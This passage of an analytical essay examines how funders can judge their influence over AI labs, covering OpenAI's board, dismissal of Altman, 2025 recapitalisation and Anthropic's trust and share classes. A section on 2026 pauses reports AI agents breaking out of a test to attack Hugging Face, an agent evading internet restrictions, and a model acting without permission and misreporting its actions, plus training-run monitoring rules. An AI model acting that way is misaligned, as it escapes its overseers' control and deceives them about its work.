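| Replacement money is certain after 3 months | 3.0 months | 0.30 months |
| The chance of the long wait is 50% | 13.5 months | 1.35 months |
| The short wait lasts 6 months | 7.8 months | 0.78 months |
| The long wait lasts 60 months | 8.7 months | 0.87 months |
| The lab accounts for 2% of the field's pace | 5.1 months | 0.10 months |
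| The lab accounts for 30% of the field's pace | 5.1 months | 1.53 months |
| Certain replacement after 3 months, 2% of the pace | 3.0 months | 0.06 months |
| 50% chance of a 60-month wait, otherwise 6 months, 30% of the pace | 33 months | 9.9 months |

Estimates of the effect on the field run from two days to ten months, and none of the assumptions behind either figure is absurd. Each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of the long wait adds 2.1 months to the lab's head start. A small chance that the money never comes has an even larger effect. If the funder shifts 5 percentage points of probability from the short wait to a ten-year wait, the average rises by nearly six months.

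This multiplication also leaves out what happens at rival labs. While the lab waits for money, its future researchers may do similar work there. If half of the lost progress happens at rivals anyway, the field gains only 0.26 months from the gift instead of 0.51. But a new competitor may make the rivals hurry. If they would work 5% more slowly without it, the field gains 0.74 months instead of 0.51.

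Tallinn's critics think this second effect is much larger. They point out that Google's executives held back from investing heavily in language models even after GPT-3, and treated the matter as an emergency only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. One critic guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. If that guess is anywhere near right, a lab's share of the field's research is a poor measure of its effect on the field.

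Tallinn told Hsu that when one company holds back a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, it may relieve the pressure on all the others. A funder who expects to encourage such decisions should estimate their effect separately. For example, a 5% chance of persuading a lab to delay a dangerous model by six months gives an expected delay of 0.3 months. The funder can't just subtract this from the 0.51-month speed-up, because delaying one dangerous model is different from speeding up the whole field. Some funders will end up with sign uncertainty, which means they don't know whether the investment does good or harm on balance.

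### Evidence that could narrow the estimate

Rival offers are the best evidence of how long a lab would take to replace a funder's money. If Amodei received any in 2021, they would show who was willing to fund the company, when, and on what terms. The venture firms that declined could also say whether they objected to the founders' plans or only to the company's structure.

OpenAI's history provides a rough comparison. The lab waited up to two years to fully replace Musk's funding, from his last quarterly payment in 2017 to the first sale of stakes in 2019. That is close to the long wait in the example, although other donors kept the lab running in the meantime. The new investors also expected a return, so their money came on different terms from the donations.

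How much the money changes depends heavily on when it is given. Amodei's group had already built GPT-3 by 2021, which should have made fundraising easier than it was for OpenAI in 2018. A foundation that joined the professional investors in Anthropic's Series H round in 2026 almost certainly made nothing happen sooner.

A funder can estimate how much a lab speeds up the field by looking at how quickly rivals match its new models. If they usually do so within weeks, the field would be only slightly slower without the lab, unless the rivals are copying its methods. Tallinn and his critics both relied largely on impressions when they argued about the effect of investors' endorsement. A survey could help by asking Anthropic's first fifty employees why they joined, whether the investors' names mattered, and where they would otherwise have worked.

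A funder's influence on a lab's behaviour is easier to judge if the funder records what it asked for and what the lab then did. Tallinn, for instance, argued for giving Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted, a seat on Anthropic's board. One critic suggested that he also publish his concerns about a company before investing in it. Publishing them would weaken the signal of approval that worried Dai and would warn engineers considering joining. If the funder also published its estimate of the replacement time, other people could later check its judgement without relying on what it remembers after the shares have risen 260-fold.

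## Testing the controls donors obtained at OpenAI

A donor to a lab gets no shares and so no shareholder's vote. Any say over the lab has to come from something else, such as a promise in its founding documents, a seat on its board, or a nonprofit parent with power over the company, all of which OpenAI has had.

### Four tests of a control right

A control right is a power to decide something at the lab or to stop it. A funder can judge one by asking:

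1. Who appoints the people who hold the right?
2. Who can remove them?
3. Who depends on whom for money?
4. Has anyone used the right against the lab's commercial interest, and did the decision hold?

Before paying, a funder can usually check the legal documents to see who can appoint and remove directors and committee members. Members of a safety committee will rarely oppose a chief executive who picked them, and directors have less freedom when shareholders can dismiss them.

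Financial incentives can make a nonprofit's formal right to control a lab ineffective. A nonprofit that pays a lab's whole budget can stop the lab by ending the payments, but one whose wealth consists of the lab's shares loses money whenever it slows the lab down. Such a nonprofit also depends on the lab's researchers, because its shares would be worth little if they left.

Evidence of use is the hardest to get. An unused power may still work, since managers may drop plans they expect the board to reject. But outsiders can't tell whether a power is unused for that reason or because nobody would dare to use it.

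### The promises in the 2016 tax application

When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the Internal Revenue Service that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organisations and no role in developing commercial products. According to TRT World, it also said that it would make its research freely available, share software under open-source licences and keep ownership of its inventions. Three years later it had a for-profit subsidiary and a partnership with Microsoft, and it now sells chatbots and coding tools.

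Donors who relied on these statements had very little control. The statements gave them no power to appoint or remove anyone, and most described plans, which an organisation may change. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, said that OpenAI had to report such changes on its annual tax returns and had done so. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the mission had stayed the same and that products and commercial partnerships helped to achieve it.

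The donors' only real power was to stop giving. Musk stopped, and the lab found other money. He later sued to make the founding promises binding. A donor who cares about open research would do better to require it in the grant agreement and pay in instalments that end if the lab stops publishing.

### Open Philanthropy's board seat

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 came with a firmer right, a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support and the board seat instead. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee the lab's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

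Open Philanthropy thought general support was probably useful in itself, but said the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be far more influential than any group that only studied the risks. It also thought that, since nobody could plan for such a world in detail, it made sense to be close to the people who would be making decisions. OpenAI had at first stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, but it thought new ones might arise and expected the partnership to help the two organisations discuss them.

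Karnofsky's seat gave him one vote on a board that other people controlled. In its account of the deal, Open Philanthropy mentions no right to name his successor or to keep the seat after the last payment. The grant had some financial importance at first, since $10 million a year equaled about a fifth of what OpenAI raised in 2018. It lost that importance in 2019, when OpenAI began selling stakes to investors.

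Open Philanthropy disclosed unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two leading labs of the kind it wanted to work with, so two of the people helping it assess OpenAI worked there. These ties probably gave Karnofsky better information than a stranger would have, but they would also have made it more painful to criticise the lab or walk away from it.

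The grant page lists three questions for later review: whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, and whether the two organisations still agreed about the main risks. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

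The page gives no results, and later events only partly answer the questions. OpenAI clearly remained a leading lab. Agreement is more doubtful, since the Amodeis left to help found Anthropic and Christiano left in 2021 to start a nonprofit research centre. Karnofsky gave up his board seat the same year. An outsider can't easily judge whether he changed any decision at OpenAI, because advice given in weekly meetings leaves little record.

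The grant may also have contributed indirectly to Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, the boldest use anyone has made of the nonprofit's powers. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and was one of the directors who voted to dismiss him. Karnofsky's presence may have helped bring her onto the board, though the dismissal was probably not a planned result of the grant.

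### The capped-profit company

OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit subsidiary limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment and owed the nonprofit the rest. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, give the multiple as 100, so an investor who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million. Later investors had lower caps. The paper quotes a critic in the Observer who thought the cap "so high that it might as well not exist".

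On paper, the nonprofit had strong control over this company. The nonprofit's board had authority over the company's management, and the company had a legal duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI had also reserved artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided never to sell it.

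But the company depended on outside money, since the nonprofit that controlled it could no longer afford to run it. By 2024, according to Feldman and colleagues, Microsoft held a 49% stake and a right to up to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recouped its investment.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. It explained publicly that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The press reported at the time that some directors, including OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also worried that he was selling the technology too fast despite the risks. Safety was therefore not the only reason for the dismissal, though the decision plainly went against the company's commercial interest.

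The board had the legal power to do this, but within days it had to take him back. Feldman and colleagues report that 91% of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Microsoft was ready to hire them, which made the threat credible. If the directors had refused, much the same team might have built much the same systems inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in.

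One failure doesn't prove that the board's power was always ineffective. The directors acted suddenly and explained themselves poorly, and a board that had prepared its staff and investors might have held on. But preparing them would have been difficult, because it would also have warned Altman. Sutskever left the board and, in May 2024, the company. Jan Leike, who had led the long-term safety team with him, left OpenAI at the same time.

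The episode also changed the controls. The board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* lists its leaders as Altman and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The chief executive was therefore helping to lead the review of his own company's safety, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs the committee.

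Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to Altman's removal and return. An October 2024 funding round valued the company at $157 billion, and the investment would reportedly turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. New investors could therefore pressure the nonprofit to give up control without holding a seat on its board.

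### Who controls OpenAI after the 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder that ran charitable projects in health care, education and science. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The recapitalisation, which reorganised OpenAI's ownership, took effect on October 28, 2025.

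According to OpenAI, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All shareholders now own ordinary shares, with no cap on profits. The Foundation also has a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

OpenAI said it needed a structure that would let it raise capital and attract and keep staff. It also argued that the Foundation's resources would grow with the company. In an earlier statement, OpenAI predicted that a stake of more than $100 billion would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations in the world.

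The Foundation does well on the appointment test because it alone appoints the company's directors, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms. But no donor appoints the Foundation's own directors, who fill vacancies on their board themselves. The people who gave OpenAI its first $137 million therefore have no vote on who controls it today.

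The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but shareholders can also do so by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of critics that includes former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, cites the clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that allows this. Shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* is therefore not quite right to say that only the Foundation can remove directors.

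At the ownership shares of October 2025, with one vote per share, everyone except the Foundation held 74% of the votes. They would have needed about nine-tenths of those votes to reach two-thirds of the total. The Foundation could not block them with its 26% alone, but it could together with Microsoft. Because the Foundation would also choose the replacements, the clause is better suited to removing a troublesome director than to taking over the board.

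The larger weakness is that the two boards are almost the same. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who served only the Foundation. Both may attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. David Vélez and Robin Vince, finance executives who joined in July 2026, sit on both boards.

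If the Foundation wanted to replace the company's whole board, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be voting on their own seats. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. Not For Private Gain argues that directors who owe duties to both the public and the shareholders will struggle to keep those duties separate, even if they act in good faith. Transformer says the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

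Some directors also have private interests in OpenAI's business partners. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page from autumn 2026, draws on documents from Musk's lawsuit. It says Altman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreement. Taylor, who chairs the board, also runs Sierra, another OpenAI partner. These interests give the directors personal reasons to want OpenAI to keep growing, though they don't prove that anyone made a bad decision.

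Safety decisions have stronger protection. The company's directors may consider only the mission when making them, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board. The committee can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Hedley, who had helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, still called these powers "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

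His coalition considered the result much better than the 2024 proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. For example, the rule that puts the mission first does not clearly cover lobbying. The Foundation has also lost its special right to govern artificial general intelligence, and Microsoft's rights now extend to that technology. The full description of the committee's powers seems to be in a private document from September 2024. A few part-time directors can hardly supervise thousands of employees without a staff of their own.

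Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, was harsher, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Altman's dismissal in 2023 is some evidence that the nonprofit tried to do so, but his return supports Weissman's conclusion.

### What the nonprofit gained and gave up in money

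To see how the change affected the nonprofit's wealth, suppose investors put $10 billion into the capped-profit company, all with a 100-fold cap. They would receive the first $1 trillion of value, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. Under the new structure, the nonprofit has 26% of the shares whatever the company is worth.

Later investors had lower caps, so the table also shows an illustrative 20-fold cap, under which investors would receive only the first $200 billion.

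| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share with a 100-fold cap | With a 20-fold cap | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $300 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $800 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With a 100-fold cap, the nonprofit is better off with shares until the company is worth about $1.35 trillion, and worse off beyond that. With a 20-fold cap, that threshold is $270 billion. Whether the Foundation got a good deal therefore depends on the actual caps, which, as Not For Private Gain complained, OpenAI had not disclosed.

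The comparison also depends on probabilities. Suppose the company will be worth $5 trillion with probability p and $500 billion otherwise. With a 100-fold cap, the nonprofit's expected value is p × $4 trillion. With shares, it is (1 − p) × $130 billion + p × $1.3 trillion. The two are equal when p is about 4.6%. If p is higher, the nonprofit gave up more than it gained on average, though it exchanged an unlikely payoff for one it could count on.

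The example leaves out the warrant, any future share issues and the nonprofit's small direct stake in the old company, which press reports put at about 2%. If the company is worth $500 billion and the number of shares stays the same, a tenfold rise in the share price would bring its value to about $5 trillion. The warrant would therefore start to pay only around the bottom row of the table. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could tempt the safety committee to favour speed. But a delay of a few months should matter little, because the payout depends on the share price at the end of 15 years.

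The ordinary shares give the Foundation a more immediate financial reason to avoid delays. At the values OpenAI had reached by 2025, it would not have had this reason under the 100-fold cap that applied before the recapitalisation. If a pause cut the company's value from $500 billion to $450 billion, the Foundation would lose $13 billion, whereas a nonprofit under the cap would lose nothing. The cap would create the stronger incentive if the company were far more valuable. A fall from $5 trillion to $4.5 trillion would lose the Foundation $130 billion and the nonprofit under the cap $500 billion.

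### Did the Foundation cause the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI stopped or slowed its work several times in 2026. In July, its AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Meanwhile, it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. In September, it stopped training its most capable models after another agent got past its internet restrictions, and it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

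These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably reduced its revenue, so they could be the evidence of use that Weissman found missing. But the available accounts mostly show managers and staff applying the company's own rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the August slowdown to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains both the pauses and the decision to release the model at length, but mentions neither the Foundation's board nor its safety committee.

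The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model sometimes acted without permission and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

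Decisions to stop a training run are made even further from the board. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes rules under which automated monitors must alert internal teams within 30 minutes. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. A committee of part-time directors could not realistically make that decision, but it could check whether staff follow the rules. It could have checked the response to an incident in September, when, Mint reports, the monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later.

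The committee may still have had a role. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says that it makes the final decision on releases such as Astra. If so, it presumably allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. It may also have questioned managers in private or persuaded them to wait. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its safety work.

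A later OpenAI post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), is no clearer. It says that the company's safety decisions "may be reviewed" by an internal advisory group and overseen by the Foundation's committee. This describes what the committee is allowed to do but doesn't say whether it reviewed any of the pauses.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. Florida's attorney general was already suing it over product safety and asked a court to bar it from developing new products without safety standards approved by an outside party, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Another incident could have cost the company more than delaying a product. OpenAI may have stopped out of self-interest, so the pauses are weak evidence that the Foundation can make it act against that interest.

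The committee depends on OpenAI's staff for much of its information, and outsiders disagree about the state of the teams that supply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and the Report Card repeats this as fact. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team still exists.

Christiano's appointment adds expertise and an unusually frank critic. In 2017 he was one of the two OpenAI researchers advising Open Philanthropy, and he now helps oversee the lab from the Foundation's side. On the day he joined, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. As a rough statement of belief, he put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also said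 that he was not endorsing OpenAI's practices by joining, and asked people to judge all labs by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

Written records of the committee's decisions would be the most useful thing to verify. Not For Private Gain recommends that the attorneys general require the committee to document important safety decisions as it makes them. If those records showed that the committee had refused to release a model that managers wanted to release, and that the model had stayed unreleased, the Foundation's control would pass the test that the 2023 board failed.

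## Testing the controls investors accepted at Anthropic

Anthropic's early funders bought shares, which OpenAI's donors could not do, but many still got little formal say. FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and Wei Dai recalled that smaller investors in the first round would have had none either. These investors backed founders who shared their concerns about AI and largely trusted them to act on those concerns.

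Anthropic's founders made it a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its directors must weigh that purpose, the shareholders' interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. They may therefore give up profit for safety, but nothing specifies how much. Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, so they can vote out a board that they think gives up too much.

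Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to address that weakness. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its charter at the close of its Series C round to give the trust its own class of stock, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust has five seats, and no trustee may have a financial stake in Anthropic.

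The trust improves on OpenAI's design in one respect. It would lose nothing if Anthropic's share price fell, whereas the OpenAI Foundation loses money if a delay lowers OpenAI's. The trust's weakness is that Anthropic has a say in who oversees it, while early investors have no formal role. Sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*.

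### The five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026 with five classes of shares. The table draws on accounts of its prospectus from thezvi, NDTV Profit (*Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*) and Libnanews (*Anthropic*).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Ordinary matters, one vote per share | Yes |
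| N | Google, Amazon and others | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of the board | No |
| F | Founder LLC, for seven founders | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Special matters only | No |

Class A shareholders vote on shareholder proposals and help elect the directors the trust does not choose. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. An investor can't use Class N shares to influence Anthropic but can sell them to someone who wants a vote.

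The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the total vote, more than all the Class A shares combined. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share carries about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote, and its vote count adjusts automatically to stay at 50.1%. If Anthropic issued a billion new Class A shares, the Class F share would gain slightly more than a billion votes.

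Each of the seven members of Founder LLC has one vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four can therefore direct the share, though some decisions need more than a simple majority. Dario Amodei can't direct it alone. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

If the members can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, subject to a quorum. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three. If Class A holders favour a proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes divide in the same way and the proposal passes. Outside shareholders could therefore decide an ordinary vote if the founders were deadlocked, but probably not otherwise.

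*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that the supervoting power was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. In its filing, Anthropic called the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). It also acknowledged that the arrangement could make an unwanted merger harder and that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders (UA.News, *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC). A funder worried about safety may welcome the founders' protection from shareholders who want faster releases, but the arrangement also protects them from shareholders who want Anthropic to slow down.

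### How the founders keep their votes after giving away stock

The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, and would normally lose most of their votes by giving it away. The Class F share prevents this because its voting weight doesn't depend on how many other shares they own.

After the listing, each founder's Class A holding also carried about 1.6% of the total votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together with the Class F share, this gave the seven founders about 61% of the votes. If they all gave away 80% of their Class A shares, along with the votes attached to them, they would still have more than 52%.

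Founders may not have to give up even the votes on shares they donate. Dario Amodei has irrevocable proxies over 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, which means he can vote the shares and the funds can't withdraw that permission. Those shares made up only about 2% of his holding at the listing, but a founder could attach the same condition to much larger gifts. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, by contrast, gets Class N shares, which nobody votes until the fund sells them.

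### Who can overrule the trust

The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly. It would have to replace directors who support him and rely on the new majority to dismiss him. That is at least one more step than OpenAI's directors needed to dismiss Sam Altman, which they did in a single decision, and it would give Anthropic's founders extra time to organise a response.

The founders may also be able to override the trustees directly if the employees vote with them, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Employees vote through Class E shares, which thezvi says they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who have given up more of their wealth therefore have more votes, and they may be more willing than ordinary shareholders to accept a delay. But they also work for the founders, and the causes they support will get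 less money if the share price falls.

If the founders need the employees' votes, the employees can protect the trust by refusing to vote with them. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get their way in 2023, but Anthropic's could do it by voting. The trust's position in a serious conflict would depend heavily on which side the employees believed.

Critics had complained for years before the listing that shareholders could overrule the trust under conditions that Anthropic had not fully disclosed.

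The founders lose their own power if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days and a further 450 days then pass. At that point Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Five of the seven would have to leave, and the remaining two would keep control for about another year and a half. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. The Class E shares expire when the arrangement ends.

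The trust would still choose most of the directors, and Class A shareholders would choose the rest. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, a structure companies once commonly used against hostile takeovers. If the Class T stock also disappeared, the public benefit provisions would still bind the directors, but no one independent of the shareholders would choose who the directors are.

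Without the Class F and Class E votes, the trustees would be much harder to overrule. But thezvi expects the founders to keep control until well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, the trust will reach full strength only after the decisions that worried the early funders have been made.

### Has the trust had real influence?

In 2025 the Anthropic employee who had defended the company against Tallinn's critics also defended the trust, which he considered important enough that he would quit if Anthropic abolished it without a good replacement. One critic accepted that the trust had formal power but thought Anthropic's leaders had at least comparable influence over who joined the board.

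The trust was slow to use its rights. It appointed its first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, on May 29, 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, although the site's fact-check could not confirm that he was the first. By the time of the argument in 2025, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had chosen only two of the five directors, Kreps and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. The other three were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, the biggest investor in the Series C round.

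The trust also had trouble keeping its seats filled. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, a research institute, and that Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US AI Safety Institute. Both had respectable reasons, but their departures left three trustees to oversee a fast-growing company, and there were still only four in 2025.

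The employee replied that the trust had no deadline for appointing a director, and that taking a few months to find the right person was fine. By then the board was full. The critic answered that the delay had lasted much longer than a few months.

They also argued about a *Time* article that paraphrased Anthropic's general counsel as assuring investors that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. If he did say that, management was presenting the trust to investors as unlikely to act against the chief executive. But both sides agreed that the article contained errors, so it is weak evidence.

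Another complaint was about the kind of people the trust appointed. Anthropic praised both Kreps and Hastings for their experience building large companies. Luke Muehlhauser, the safety researcher Tallinn had wanted on the board, got a seat but gave it up in 2024.

The trust has looked more active since then. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic stressed his experience of bringing medicines to market in a heavily regulated industry. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board in February 2026, but Longterm Wiki could not establish whether the trust chose him. The two men are the only members of the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust chose at least half of its members.

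The trustees have changed too. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined as two founding trustees ended their terms, according to Anthropic. When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined later, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how it develops and releases AI. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined on October 21, 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. There are apparently five trustees now, these three plus Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

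The five trustees are distinguished, but thezvi calls them a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems right. None of them is mainly known for technical work on AI safety. Christiano was known for that work, but he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees without that background will depend more on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

Anthropic's leaders also have a formal part in choosing directors. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on its nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. Oddly, then, the trust's power over the board allows an executive to help select directors.

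The directors may also have more at stake than the trustees do. Hastings held only 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the listing price, but a donor-advised fund that he set up expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. If the fund bought them, he would have a reason to want a high share price, because the fund would have more to give to charity, even though he wouldn't get richer himself.

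Appointments alone can't settle the dispute, because the trustees might choose the same people whether they agreed with management or deferred to it. They would give much stronger evidence of independence by appointing someone the founders had opposed or removing a director for neglecting safety. They are not known to have done either.

### The disputed promise not to advance the frontier

One critic says Dustin Moskovitz, an early supporter of Anthropic, sincerely believed that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. When the critic raised this with several employees, they said it had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities for a time. This account of Moskovitz's belief is second-hand, and it doesn't establish who gave him the idea or in what words.

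Another critic had the same impression, taking Anthropic's March 2023 statement of its safety views to mean that it would compete on reliability and safety and avoid releasing models much more capable than its rivals'. A month later, the press published a leaked summary of Anthropic's pitch to Series C investors. Some readers took it as a sign that the company's leaders thought they had to race, and these readers resented learning this from a journalist.

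In 2025 the second critic conceded that none of Anthropic's models had gone far beyond the best of the time. Anthropic might have been holding back, or it might have had nothing better to release. That ambiguity was gone by autumn 2026, when thezvi judged Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model on offer. He also reads the prospectus as putting AI that helps build better AI at the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

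Anthropic competes at the frontier because it thinks safety work depends on being there. Its filing describes capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's position on AI legislation. The list includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin also lists the company's in-house chip team, its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its use of Claude to speed up AI research. Dario Amodei replied that these were ordinary.

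Anthropic's reason has some merit. A lab far behind the leaders can't test the most dangerous systems before anyone else, and its rivals have less reason to copy its precautions. But the same argument justifies an advance by Anthropic every time a rival makes one, so a funder who had invested in the hope of restraint could not rely on getting it.

Even if Moskovitz did receive an assurance, nobody has produced a text that defines "advancing the frontier" or gives investors a remedy. The phrase could cover any model that scores 2% higher than the best rival, or only a model that can do something new. Without an agreed definition, Anthropic could sincerely believe that it had kept its word while Moskovitz believed that it hadn't.

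### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic put its promise to pause in writing in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which said it would stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Christiano, who had recently become a trustee, encouraged people to support such policies but warned that voluntary commitments were unlikely to have adequate oversight and were no substitute for regulation.

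The pledge lasted 29 months, until version 3.0 of the policy dropped it, effective February 24, 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has questioned the method of one of these reports but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi.

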